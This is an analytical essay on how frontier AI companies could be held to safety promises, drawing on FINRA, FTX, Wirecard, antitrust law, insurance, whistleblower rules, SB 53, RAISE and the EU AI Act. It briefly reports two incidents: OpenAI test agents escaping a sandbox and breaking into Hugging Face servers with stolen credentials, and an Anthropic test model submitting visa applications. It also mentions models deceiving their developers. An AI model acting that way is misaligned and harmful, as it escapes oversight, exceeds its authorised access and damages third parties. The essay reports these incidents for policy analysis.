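Congress can give private organizations only limited government power, which constrains how strong a self-regulatory body could be. Law scholar Kevin Frazier explains these limits in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026). Private experts may help regulate an industry as long as public officials keep the final authority. The more power a private body has to compel companies, the more supervision and opportunity for appeal the law is likely to require.

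FINRA ran into this limit when it tried to expel a member, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure. Alpine sued, and in 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had reviewed the merits, because expulsion can put a brokerage out of business. An AI body that blocked the release of a model worth billions of dollars would face a similar challenge.

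Frazier argues that adding government review would remove much of the reason for choosing self-regulation, because each layer makes the body slower and more like an ordinary agency. In the 1930s, an SEC chairman described the government's role as keeping a shotgun "behind the door", for use only if the stock exchanges failed to regulate themselves. Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges in 1975, after gaps in their self-regulation had emerged. Frazier expects government control over an AI version of FINRA to grow in the same way.

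He is probably right about the direction, but it is less clear that this would be a failure. FINRA still does most routine inspections of brokers, which the SEC would otherwise have to staff and fund. A body would still be useful if it could test models quickly and had to wait for a government decision only when it wanted to block one. In Frazier's own plan, private experts similarly run tests, while public agencies make the decisions that force a company to act.

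The main difference is that he would set up several smaller bodies. One for cyberattacks might answer to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum requirements for the tests. This would put specialists in charge of each subject, but some of the most worrying behavior does not fall under any one agency. If a model deceives its testers, for example, that affects the results of every test.

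*Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies easier to challenge, so industry self-regulation will become a main way of governing AI in the near term. That forecast may be good, but it also suggests that the self-regulation will be weak, since in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues an industry can keep out a weaker government with less strict rules of its own.

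### The antitrust problem

The planned Authority would avoid most of the constitutional problems, because a private organization with voluntary membership exercises no government power. But without government supervision, it would be harder to defend under antitrust law, which forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade.

If three companies adopt the same test for whether a model can help with cyberattacks, customers can compare the results and each company still decides what to sell. That is usually lawful. But if the companies agree that none will release a model until all three have passed, they jointly limit what customers can buy and protect each other from being overtaken. A court could see this as a cartel even if all three sincerely wanted to prevent an accident.

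Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. FINRA has more freedom to restrict competition because the SEC reviews its rules, and courts have held that this kind of supervision can displace antitrust law.

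On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development. The case looks hard to win on public statements alone, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, and American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation. A standards body that coordinated a slowdown, as Hassabis suggested, would give future plaintiffs an actual agreement to cite as evidence.

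Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Labs can share test methods with little legal risk, but agreeing to delay a product is much riskier, so each position makes sense for a different kind of work. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the question in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

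Thomas suggests starting without waiting for Congress by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors and shield them from antitrust claims. CAISI would approve the resulting standards, and the government could refuse to buy AI from companies that did not follow them. This would give the body some leverage, but it would also bring back the federal role that the administration could not agree on in September.

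### Competing verifiers and a mutual insurer

Two other designs would avoid relying on a single industry body. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, includes licensed *independent verification organizations*, private groups that check whether an AI developer meets safety requirements. If one became careless, the authorities could revoke its license without shutting down the whole system.

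Competition among verifiers could produce better tests or easier ones. If developers choose and pay their verifier, they have the same reason to prefer a lenient one as the plants in Gujarat had. Random assignment and repeat checks would work better here than among today's few evaluators if licensing attracted enough new organizations. Frazier's competing bodies have the same weakness, and he proposes a common federal minimum to limit it.

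The other design, which Lawfare published in September 2026, is a mutual insurer, an insurance company owned by its customers. Members pay into a shared fund that covers the harm any of them causes, so each has a financial stake in how the others behave.

Suppose five AI companies insure one another by sharing losses equally, and one releases a model that causes $5 billion in damage. Each company pays $1 billion. The four careful companies lose $4 billion in total because of another company's mistake, and that risk gives them a strong reason to inspect fellow members beforehand. But the careless company pays only a fifth of the damage it caused. Unless members inspect one another or riskier members pay higher premiums, the insurance would make carelessness cheaper.

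American nuclear plants have long had a mutual insurer, which considers the industry safety institute's ratings when setting premiums. A bad rating therefore costs an operator money even if the public never sees it. An AI insurer could use audit results in the same way, and unlike ADAM or DAXA, it would risk its own money if it ignored them.

Insurance works only for harm that somebody can be made to pay for. If the courts did not hold an AI company responsible for what its model did, the insurer would lose nothing and would have little reason to inspect. A catastrophe could also cost far more than the fund held. Fair premiums would be hard to set at first, because an AI insurer would have to price models only a few months old, whereas nuclear insurers could draw on decades of plant operation.

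## How breaches come to light and what they cost

An insurer, an industry body or a regulator can punish a company only for a breach that somebody has discovered. A company that looks only at money will therefore keep an expensive promise when

*G* < *p* × (*F* + *L*)

Here *G* is what the company gains by breaking the promise, *p* is the chance that the breach comes to light, *F* is the penalty, and *L* is the business it loses afterwards.

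Suppose an AI company has promised to finish certain safety tests before it releases a model. Finishing them would delay the release and cost $50 million. If the company skips them, there is a 10% chance that a regulator finds out and fines it $1 million. The expected fine is $100,000, so the company saves 500 times as much as it expects to lose. Even if the regulator were certain to find out, the company would come out $49 million ahead.

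At a 10% chance of discovery, the company would change its decision only if the fine were $500 million, or if it expected to lose $499 million in business on top of the $1 million fine. At a 50% chance, an expected loss of $99 million in business on top of the same fine would be enough.

The formula shows why deterrence depends on both inspections and penalties. Doubling the chance of discovery achieves very little when the penalty is tiny, and even a huge penalty is no threat if nobody is checking for breaches. Managers do not decide everything by this formula, though, because some believe in the promise and nobody knows the true value of *p*.

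### Who found the frauds

On November 2, 2022, CoinDesk published details of a leaked balance sheet from Alameda, the trading firm that was spending FTX customers' money. It listed $14.6 billion in assets, and the largest item was about $3.7 billion of FTT, a token that FTX had created. This gave readers a reason to doubt that Alameda was as rich as it looked, though the document did not show that customers' money was missing. Four days later, the head of Binance announced that his exchange would sell its FTT, worth roughly half a billion dollars. FTX's customers tried to withdraw about $6 billion within 72 hours, and FTX ran out of money to pay them.

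FTX filed for bankruptcy nine days after the leak. Customers could test its promise by asking for their money back, and once enough of them did, lying could no longer keep the company going.

Wirecard's fraud continued through more than five years of public suspicion. The *Financial Times* began questioning its accounts in 2015. In 2016 short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, published a report accusing the company of wrongdoing. A lawyer in Wirecard's Singapore office, Pav Gill, looked into suspected forgeries there in 2018, and the company pushed him out. The newspaper obtained his documents and published its first articles based on them in January 2019.

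The German authorities then acted against the people who had raised the alarm. BaFin, the financial regulator, banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against two of the paper's journalists. Prosecutors dropped that case in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed. BaFin had some reason for suspicion, since short sellers make money from false rumors as well as true ones. But its response made it riskier to investigate the company, which lowers *p* for every other firm that is hiding something.

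These cases are fairly typical. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, covers 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of them, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Money made employees more likely to come forward. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can claim part of what it recovers, employees revealed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

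No industry association seems to have been the first to expose any of the six collapses described at the start. Germany's accounting panel began examining Wirecard only after the newspaper's articles. DAXA, the group of South Korean exchanges, comes closest to an exception with its warning about WEMIX. But the token's issuer was not a member, and outsiders can count tokens on a blockchain. An association will find it much harder to expose a breach when the evidence is inside a member's office and the member doesn't want to share it.

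### What FTX paid its whistleblowers

Several people inside FTX complained, according to *Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024), by the bankruptcy court's examiner. FTX kept no record of such complaints, so a law firm working for the bankrupt company had to reconstruct them from severance agreements. The firm found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven whistleblowers and concluded that FTX's lawyers had settled the complaints without properly investigating them.

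One of the seven, a lawyer at Alameda, raised concerns about its governance and its handling of customers' funds without the necessary license. Daniel Friedberg, a senior in-house lawyer at FTX, fired the Alameda lawyer after less than three months in the job. The lawyer received $2 million. An executive at the US exchange wrote to Bankman-Fried that the group was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested that the executive apologize. The executive resigned in September 2022, two months before the collapse, with a settlement worth more than $16 million.

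Another employee, who alleged market manipulation and insider trading, got $1.8 million after less than two months in a job that paid $200,000 a year. FTX then hired that employee's law firm on a five-year contract for more than $200,000 a month. By the time FTX filed for bankruptcy, the law firm had produced one three-page memo. Some of these details come from a lawsuit against Friedberg that was still pending when Cleary reported, so no court had tested them yet.

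Most of the complaints were not about the missing billions, which only a small group of executives knew about. Companies also often settle to avoid a lawsuit, so some of the payments may not have been hush money. But an honest investigation of several of these complaints would have had to examine how FTX and Alameda handled customers' money. Buying silence was also cheap compared with the cost of exposure. If exposure would cost a firm $8 billion, the amount FTX's customers lost, spending $25 million to prevent it pays off if it lowers the chance of exposure by at least about a third of a percentage point.

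The general counsel of FTX's US business helped resolve several of these complaints. He also sat on the board of ADAM, the association whose code FTX had signed. Investigators found no evidence that he knew of the fraud. There is no sign that ADAM learned of the complaints, and its code gave him no clear reason to mention them.

In another complaint, an employee alleged that the FTX group mixed customers' funds. Reviews after the bankruptcy found that FTX had fired the employee for inappropriate conduct. But FTX was mixing customers' money with its own, so a company can have a good reason to dismiss someone whose warning still deserves an investigation.

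### How outsiders learn about failures at AI companies

Much of what the public knows about failures at AI companies comes from the companies themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, but Hugging Face could have gone public itself. A company can more easily keep quiet about a failure that stays on its own computers.

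In another failure, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications to the US government, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The administration's AI task force responded by telling companies to report and fix such behavior at once. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would "not be tolerated", Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They also plan a system for companies to report incidents early. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and the warning did not specify a penalty.

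Outside testers can also reveal breaches. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Watchdogs with no access to a company can find some breaches by comparing what it promised with what it published.

The remaining source is staff, who were the largest single source in the study of American frauds. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it. The agreements worked much like FTX's settlements, except that OpenAI threatened employees with a financial loss instead of paying them to stay silent.

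California now limits agreements of this kind. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), forbids AI developers to punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the Act. Developers also may not use contracts to prevent such reports. The largest companies must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors and officers every quarter. These requirements would make it harder to settle complaints and then forget them, as FTX did.

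If an employee proves that making a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This gives the employee an advantage in court, because the company holds most of the evidence about its own reasons.

The Act protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovers a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to a California Legislature analysis. The Act covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It also offers no reward for reporting, though rewards seem to have made a large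 difference in health care.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI shows why it matters who is on the list. By October 2, 2026, news had spread that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information*, 2026). A week later, the two sides gave conflicting public accounts (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

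OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers sent a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

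Outsiders can't tell who is right. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee may share something in good faith that a reasonable policy forbids. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, and sharing them with an evaluator that also works with its competitors is risky. But the company publicly accused three people without saying what they had shared, which gives them little specific to respond to.

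Whoever is right, other employees who read about the case learn that talking to an approved evaluator can lead to dismissal, and they may decide to say less. The researchers said they feared this. METR's access is much less useful if the people who understand the systems are afraid to explain them. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators.

Section 1107.1 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 created, may not help the three much if the dispute is only about METR. It might help if they had also raised a danger with a superior or a colleague responsible for investigating it. The two sides' public statements don't settle whether they did.

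### Fines in California, New York and Europe

The White House Accord has no penalties, so a signatory that breaks it risks only damage to its reputation and whatever action the administration decides to take. Three sets of rules attach legal consequences to similar promises.

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must summarize the catastrophic risks they assessed, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

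New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment, gives responsibility for the law to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises crypto companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI.

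The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company can show that it complies by signing and following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta did, has to convince the European Commission by other means. The Commission gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. It can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which could cost the company far more than a fine.

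| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce serious risks; the code adds a framework |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
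| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | No fine announced, it seems | None possible yet | No fine announced, it seems |

In Europe, the maximum penalty for a company with $30 billion in annual revenue is 3% of that, or $900 million. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of paying that penalty would cost the company $90 million on average, more than the $50 million it would save by skipping the tests. The same chance would cost it an average of $100,000 in California and at most $300,000 in New York.

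Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of revenue, but the record fine, €1.2 billion for Meta in 2023, was about 1% of the company's revenue. A fine of 1% would lower the average cost in the example to $30 million and make skipping the tests profitable again.

American legislators originally planned larger fines. RAISE, as first signed, allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the 2026 amendment cut both by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million while the bill was in the legislature. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power, and 30% for repeat violations, according to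 the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing, a first violation could have brought a fine of up to $50 million. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, which would have raised the chance of discovering violations.

SB 53 has a good argument behind it despite its small fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes it as a way to gather evidence for later policy while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. On this view the law mainly affects *p*, by giving watchdogs a published framework to compare with a company's conduct and giving the attorney general something to enforce. A company may also fear a public finding that it broke a safety law much more than a $1 million fine. That is plausible for a company that sells to banks and governments, but ADAM's members hoped expulsion would work the same way, and the voluntary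 promises already relied on reputation.

### The first tests of SB 53

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in SB 53 within seven months. The law did not cover it, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definitions help explain why. A company generally has to report an incident only if someone is killed or injured, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is either more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives it, but only if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe. AI agents can quietly break into another company's servers without meeting any of these conditions.

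In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed before the law passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request is welcome, and wider reporting duties would also apply to OpenAI's competitors.

A second test concerns the framework OpenAI published in May 2026, as SB 53 required. The company said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of human control, and assign each a tier from one to three. The Midas Project, the watchdog that also tracked the Seoul promises, pointed out that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers. It alleged at least three violations (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

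OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. But the older policy has no category for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, so those results can't fully replace the missing tiers.

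Judging from the published documents, the Midas Project seems to have the better argument. SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, and the framework would commit the company to nothing if the company could treat it as only an explanation. OpenAI might answer that it assigned the tiers privately, but it would still have to explain why its release reports left them out, since the law requires those reports to summarize the results of assessments made under the framework.

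Only the attorney general can bring a case, and as of early December he does not seem to have done so. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a court might treat each missing tier as a separate one. With four categories and three releases, that would make twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million, far below the $50 million in the example.

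California is investigating OpenAI over the break-in. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Besides SB 53, Bonta can use a binding agreement that OpenAI signed with his office when it changed its corporate structure in 2025, which included security commitments (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico). Alabama, which has no comparable AI law, issued its own subpoena in August (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). A subpoena can matter more than the fine that follows, because it forces a company to hand over documents that no watchdog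 could get.

### When a broken promise is deception

A company can also break older laws by failing to keep a promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

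In 2023 the FTC charged Celsius, the bankrupt crypto lender, with falsely promising customers that their deposits were safe and that they could withdraw them at any time. Celsius agreed to a judgment of $4.7 billion, which the FTC suspended so that the remaining assets could go to customers. The promise was clear and mattered to every customer, but the FTC brought the case a year after the money was gone.

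AI companies' promises vary more in how easily they could support a case:

- "We tested this model for help with biological weapons before release" is a statement of fact. If it is false, it may well be deceptive.
- "We will pause if we cannot make a model safe" is about the future. It is deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, or goes on advertising it after dropping the policy. Changing its mind and announcing the change is usually not deception.
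- "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" is too vague for anyone to prove false.

Materiality is likely to be the hardest part to prove, because a customer who wants help with spreadsheets might buy the same chatbot whether or not its maker tested it for biological risks. The FTC normally presumes that explicit advertising claims are material, but a company could argue that a pledge signed at the White House was not addressed to customers. That defense would be much weaker if the company repeated the pledge on a sales page.

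The FTC has already acted against unsupported claims about AI products. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the agency's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI. The FTC does not seem to have brought a case over a broken commitment to prevent catastrophic risks.

A first deception case often ends with an order instead of a fine, but violating the order can be expensive. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges over its privacy promises and accepted an order to keep them. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. An AI company that settled a similar case could also face a large penalty for later breaking a promise it had first made voluntarily.

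SB 53 makes part of this easier by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and by barring large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their frameworks. The attorney general would not have to show that a statement influenced a purchase. But the ban excludes good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and the maximum fine is again $1 million.

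## Industry influence over the rules

California and New York both cut the maximum fines in their AI safety laws by 90% before any company had paid one. AI companies and their trade groups had lobbied on both bills, and a company that wanted weak rules would ask for lower fines. But legislators may also have accepted the cuts to pass a first law without a long fight. We can't tell which explanation is right from the cuts alone.

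### Lobbying, expertise and capture

Companies have a legal right to lobby, and regulators need their expertise, so regulatory capture has to mean more than successful lobbying. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, 2013) sets a demanding standard. Regulation must repeatedly move away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry's deliberate efforts must be the cause.

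Since nobody can observe intentions directly, outsiders have to look for signs:

- who drafted the text;
- what changed after companies objected;
- who gave money to the people deciding;
- who moved between government and industry jobs;
- which competitors the rule burdens.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A company may hire a former official for her knowledge of the law, and a legislator may borrow a company's wording because it is clear. The signs are stronger evidence of influence when several concern the same decision and officials give no reason for it that they would have accepted from someone without money.

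### FTX in Washington

In December 2021, FTX's American derivatives business asked the CFTC for permission to clear leveraged crypto trades directly for ordinary customers. A clearinghouse stands between buyer and seller and makes sure both get paid. Normally a broker also stands between the customer and the clearinghouse, collects more cash when a trade loses money, and covers the loss if the customer can't. FTX wanted to replace the broker with software that would recheck each account every 30 seconds and sell the customer's position if the account ran short of collateral.

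FTX said automatic selling was safer because losses could not build up overnight, and it offered $250 million for a fund to cover defaults. The exchange operator CME and many brokers, who stood to lose business, reasonably objected that automatic selling could make a crash worse.

FTX also supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman introduced in August 2022. It would have put the CFTC in charge of ordinary trading in bitcoin and similar assets, and required exchanges to register and protect customers' property. Bankman-Fried said the industry needed clear federal rules. Others in crypto feared that decentralized finance, where software matches trades and there may be no company in charge, would be unable to comply. FTX could afford to comply, unlike some of its competitors.

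Bankman-Fried disclosed about $40 million in donations for the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. Prosecutors later put the total at more than $100 million, including donations in colleagues' names, and said it came from customers' money. He said his main political interest was preventing pandemics, and some of the groups he funded worked on that.

FTX also hired people who knew the CFTC well. Mark Wetjen, a former commissioner who had briefly led the agency, ran policy for the US business. Its general counsel, Ryne Miller, had worked for an earlier CFTC chairman. Rostin Behnam, then the CFTC's chairman, told senators in December 2022 that he and his staff had met Bankman-Fried's team ten times in 14 months about the clearing application.

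Most of the signs were present, yet FTX got neither the approval nor the bill it wanted. The CFTC asked for public comments, held a public discussion and had still not decided when FTX withdrew the application in November 2022. The bill never reached a vote. An applicant also has good reason to meet the agency reviewing its application. This looks like an expensive attempt at influence that had not succeeded when FTX ran out of money. FTX's derivatives unit, which the CFTC already supervised, still had its customers' assets after the collapse.

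The bill included real protections for customers' property, and Bankman-Fried supported them while his main exchange, based in the Bahamas, was spending its customers' property. A company's support for a rule is therefore poor evidence that it follows the rule.

### Fairshake and the dropped cases

The crypto industry returned to politics with far more money. Fairshake is a super PAC, a committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Most of its money came from Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fairshake and two affiliated committees spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $40 million of this went toward opposing Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and had criticized crypto. Brown lost his seat. The ads rarely mentioned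 crypto. By January 2026, Fairshake had more than $190 million for the midterms.

In 2025 the SEC dropped its lawsuits against Coinbase in February, Kraken in March and Binance in May. It also closed investigations into several other companies, including Gemini. Paul Atkins, who became SEC chairman in April, had advised crypto companies and helped lead an industry group's work on tokens. President Trump's family had a crypto business.

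The industry says the SEC refused for years to write usable rules and sued companies instead. An appeals court gave this some support in January 2025, a week before Trump took office, when it ruled that the SEC had not properly explained why it rejected Coinbase's request for new rules. The SEC said it was dropping its case against Coinbase to help it reform its approach to crypto, not because of the merits. Hester Peirce, the commissioner who led that reform, had criticized the agency's approach since well before Fairshake existed.

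Fairshake's spending also can't directly explain who ran the SEC, because the committee stayed out of the presidential race. It probably had more effect on Congress, where every member could see that Brown had lost his seat after Fairshake spent against him.

The Binance case is harder to explain by a change of legal opinion. The SEC had accused Binance of selling unregistered securities, mixing customers' assets, and misleading investors about its controls against fake trading. A new view of which tokens are securities doesn't make the last two allegations less serious. The SEC may have felt that little remained to be gained because Binance had already paid about $4.3 billion to other federal agencies, but it could have given that reason.

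### From 90 days to 30

The best-documented case in AI is the executive order of June 2, 2026, because the public can compare it with an earlier draft. The draft invited AI companies to give security agencies early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign it on May 21 with technology executives present, but he called off the ceremony hours beforehand and said the order could get in the way of America's lead over China.

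Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and David Sacks had each spoken with Trump since the previous evening. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had left his post as White House adviser on AI and crypto in March. Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that he still attended official briefings on the order that week.

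According to The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026), Musk said he spoke to Trump only after the president had declined to sign the order, and Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg. Another reported explanation for Trump's decision is that some chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft in full. The signed version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes one substantive change to the review of models, shortening the period of early access from "up to 90 days" to "up to 30 days".

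Some reports made the revision sound larger than it was. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) presents a ban on licensing requirements as part of the new version, but the same sentence was in the May draft. The sentence is also weaker than a ban, since it provides only that nothing in its section authorizes a license. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, an unnamed source credits Sacks with securing both the 30-day limit and a voluntary framework. The framework was already voluntary in the May draft, so the most he can have done on that point is stop other officials from making it mandatory.

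There are decent arguments for the shorter period. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a 90-day review could last longer than a model remains its maker's best. One industry source asked whether a company sharing a model with Washington for 90 days could still give it to allied governments to run their own safety tests. Officials need companies to raise practical questions like this. Thirty days is also about as long as METR had to examine GPT-5. Both periods are maximums, like the one in Hassabis's plan.

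But no official seems to have explained publicly why 30 days would be enough. A poll that Kahn cites found that 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. The Future of Life Institute commissioned the poll and campaigns for such rules, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

Sacks reportedly feared, plausibly, that voluntary review would turn into licensing in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn clients that companies that don't take part may be at a disadvantage for government contracts. Later in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic disable its best models anyway.

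The AI industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the May draft, and they and Google welcomed the final order (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a formal process, because the White House had been deciding case by case who could use Anthropic's Mythos model. Political spending doesn't neatly explain the outcome. Musk had spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump committee in 2025, and OpenAI still did not get the version it had supported.

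One person outside government apparently helped change a presidential order in private. That is a worrying way to make rules, even if the new number was reasonable. But it was not capture by the whole industry, because two of the most affected companies had accepted the longer review.

Zuckerberg drafted the White House Accord, according to Stan, and Meta then signed it. This is understandable for a voluntary promise, since somebody has to propose wording that companies will accept. It becomes a problem if officials treat the Accord as a reason not to pass a law.

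### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and their backers funded opposing sides in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers were Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, and it shares an adviser with Fairshake. It wants one national framework for AI instead of differing state laws, which it says would slow innovation and help China. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Some ads against him attacked his past work at the data company Palantir and didn't mention the RAISE Act, much as Fairshake's ads hadn't mentioned crypto.

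In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The company said that people who want safeguards needed organized support to counter their opponents' money. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections through its own committees and said it wanted to elect candidates who support American AI development.

These early figures suggest that the side favoring lighter rules started with several times as much money, though later spending probably changed the totals. They also show that an AI company can spend millions asking for regulation, which is a different kind of influence and needs different scrutiny.

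### The "cartel" and "regulatory capture" charges

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting a few dominant companies write them and set the pace of progress. He calls the arrangement "a cartel by any other name" in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, which Cohere published on September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, made a similar charge, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

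Gomez's main precedent is the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgage bonds before 2008. In 1975 the SEC gave three of them official status without publishing criteria for how others could earn it. Over the next 25 years it admitted a few more, but mergers brought the number back to three. The example is a good warning about the planned standards body, which would decide who may audit AI companies.

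It is less clear whether the rules would hurt Cohere, because Hassabis's plan would exempt developers below the frontier. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because Cohere releases models that customers can download and run themselves, as BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* describes. A developer cannot recall a model once customers have downloaded it, so some safety rules would be harder for Cohere to meet.

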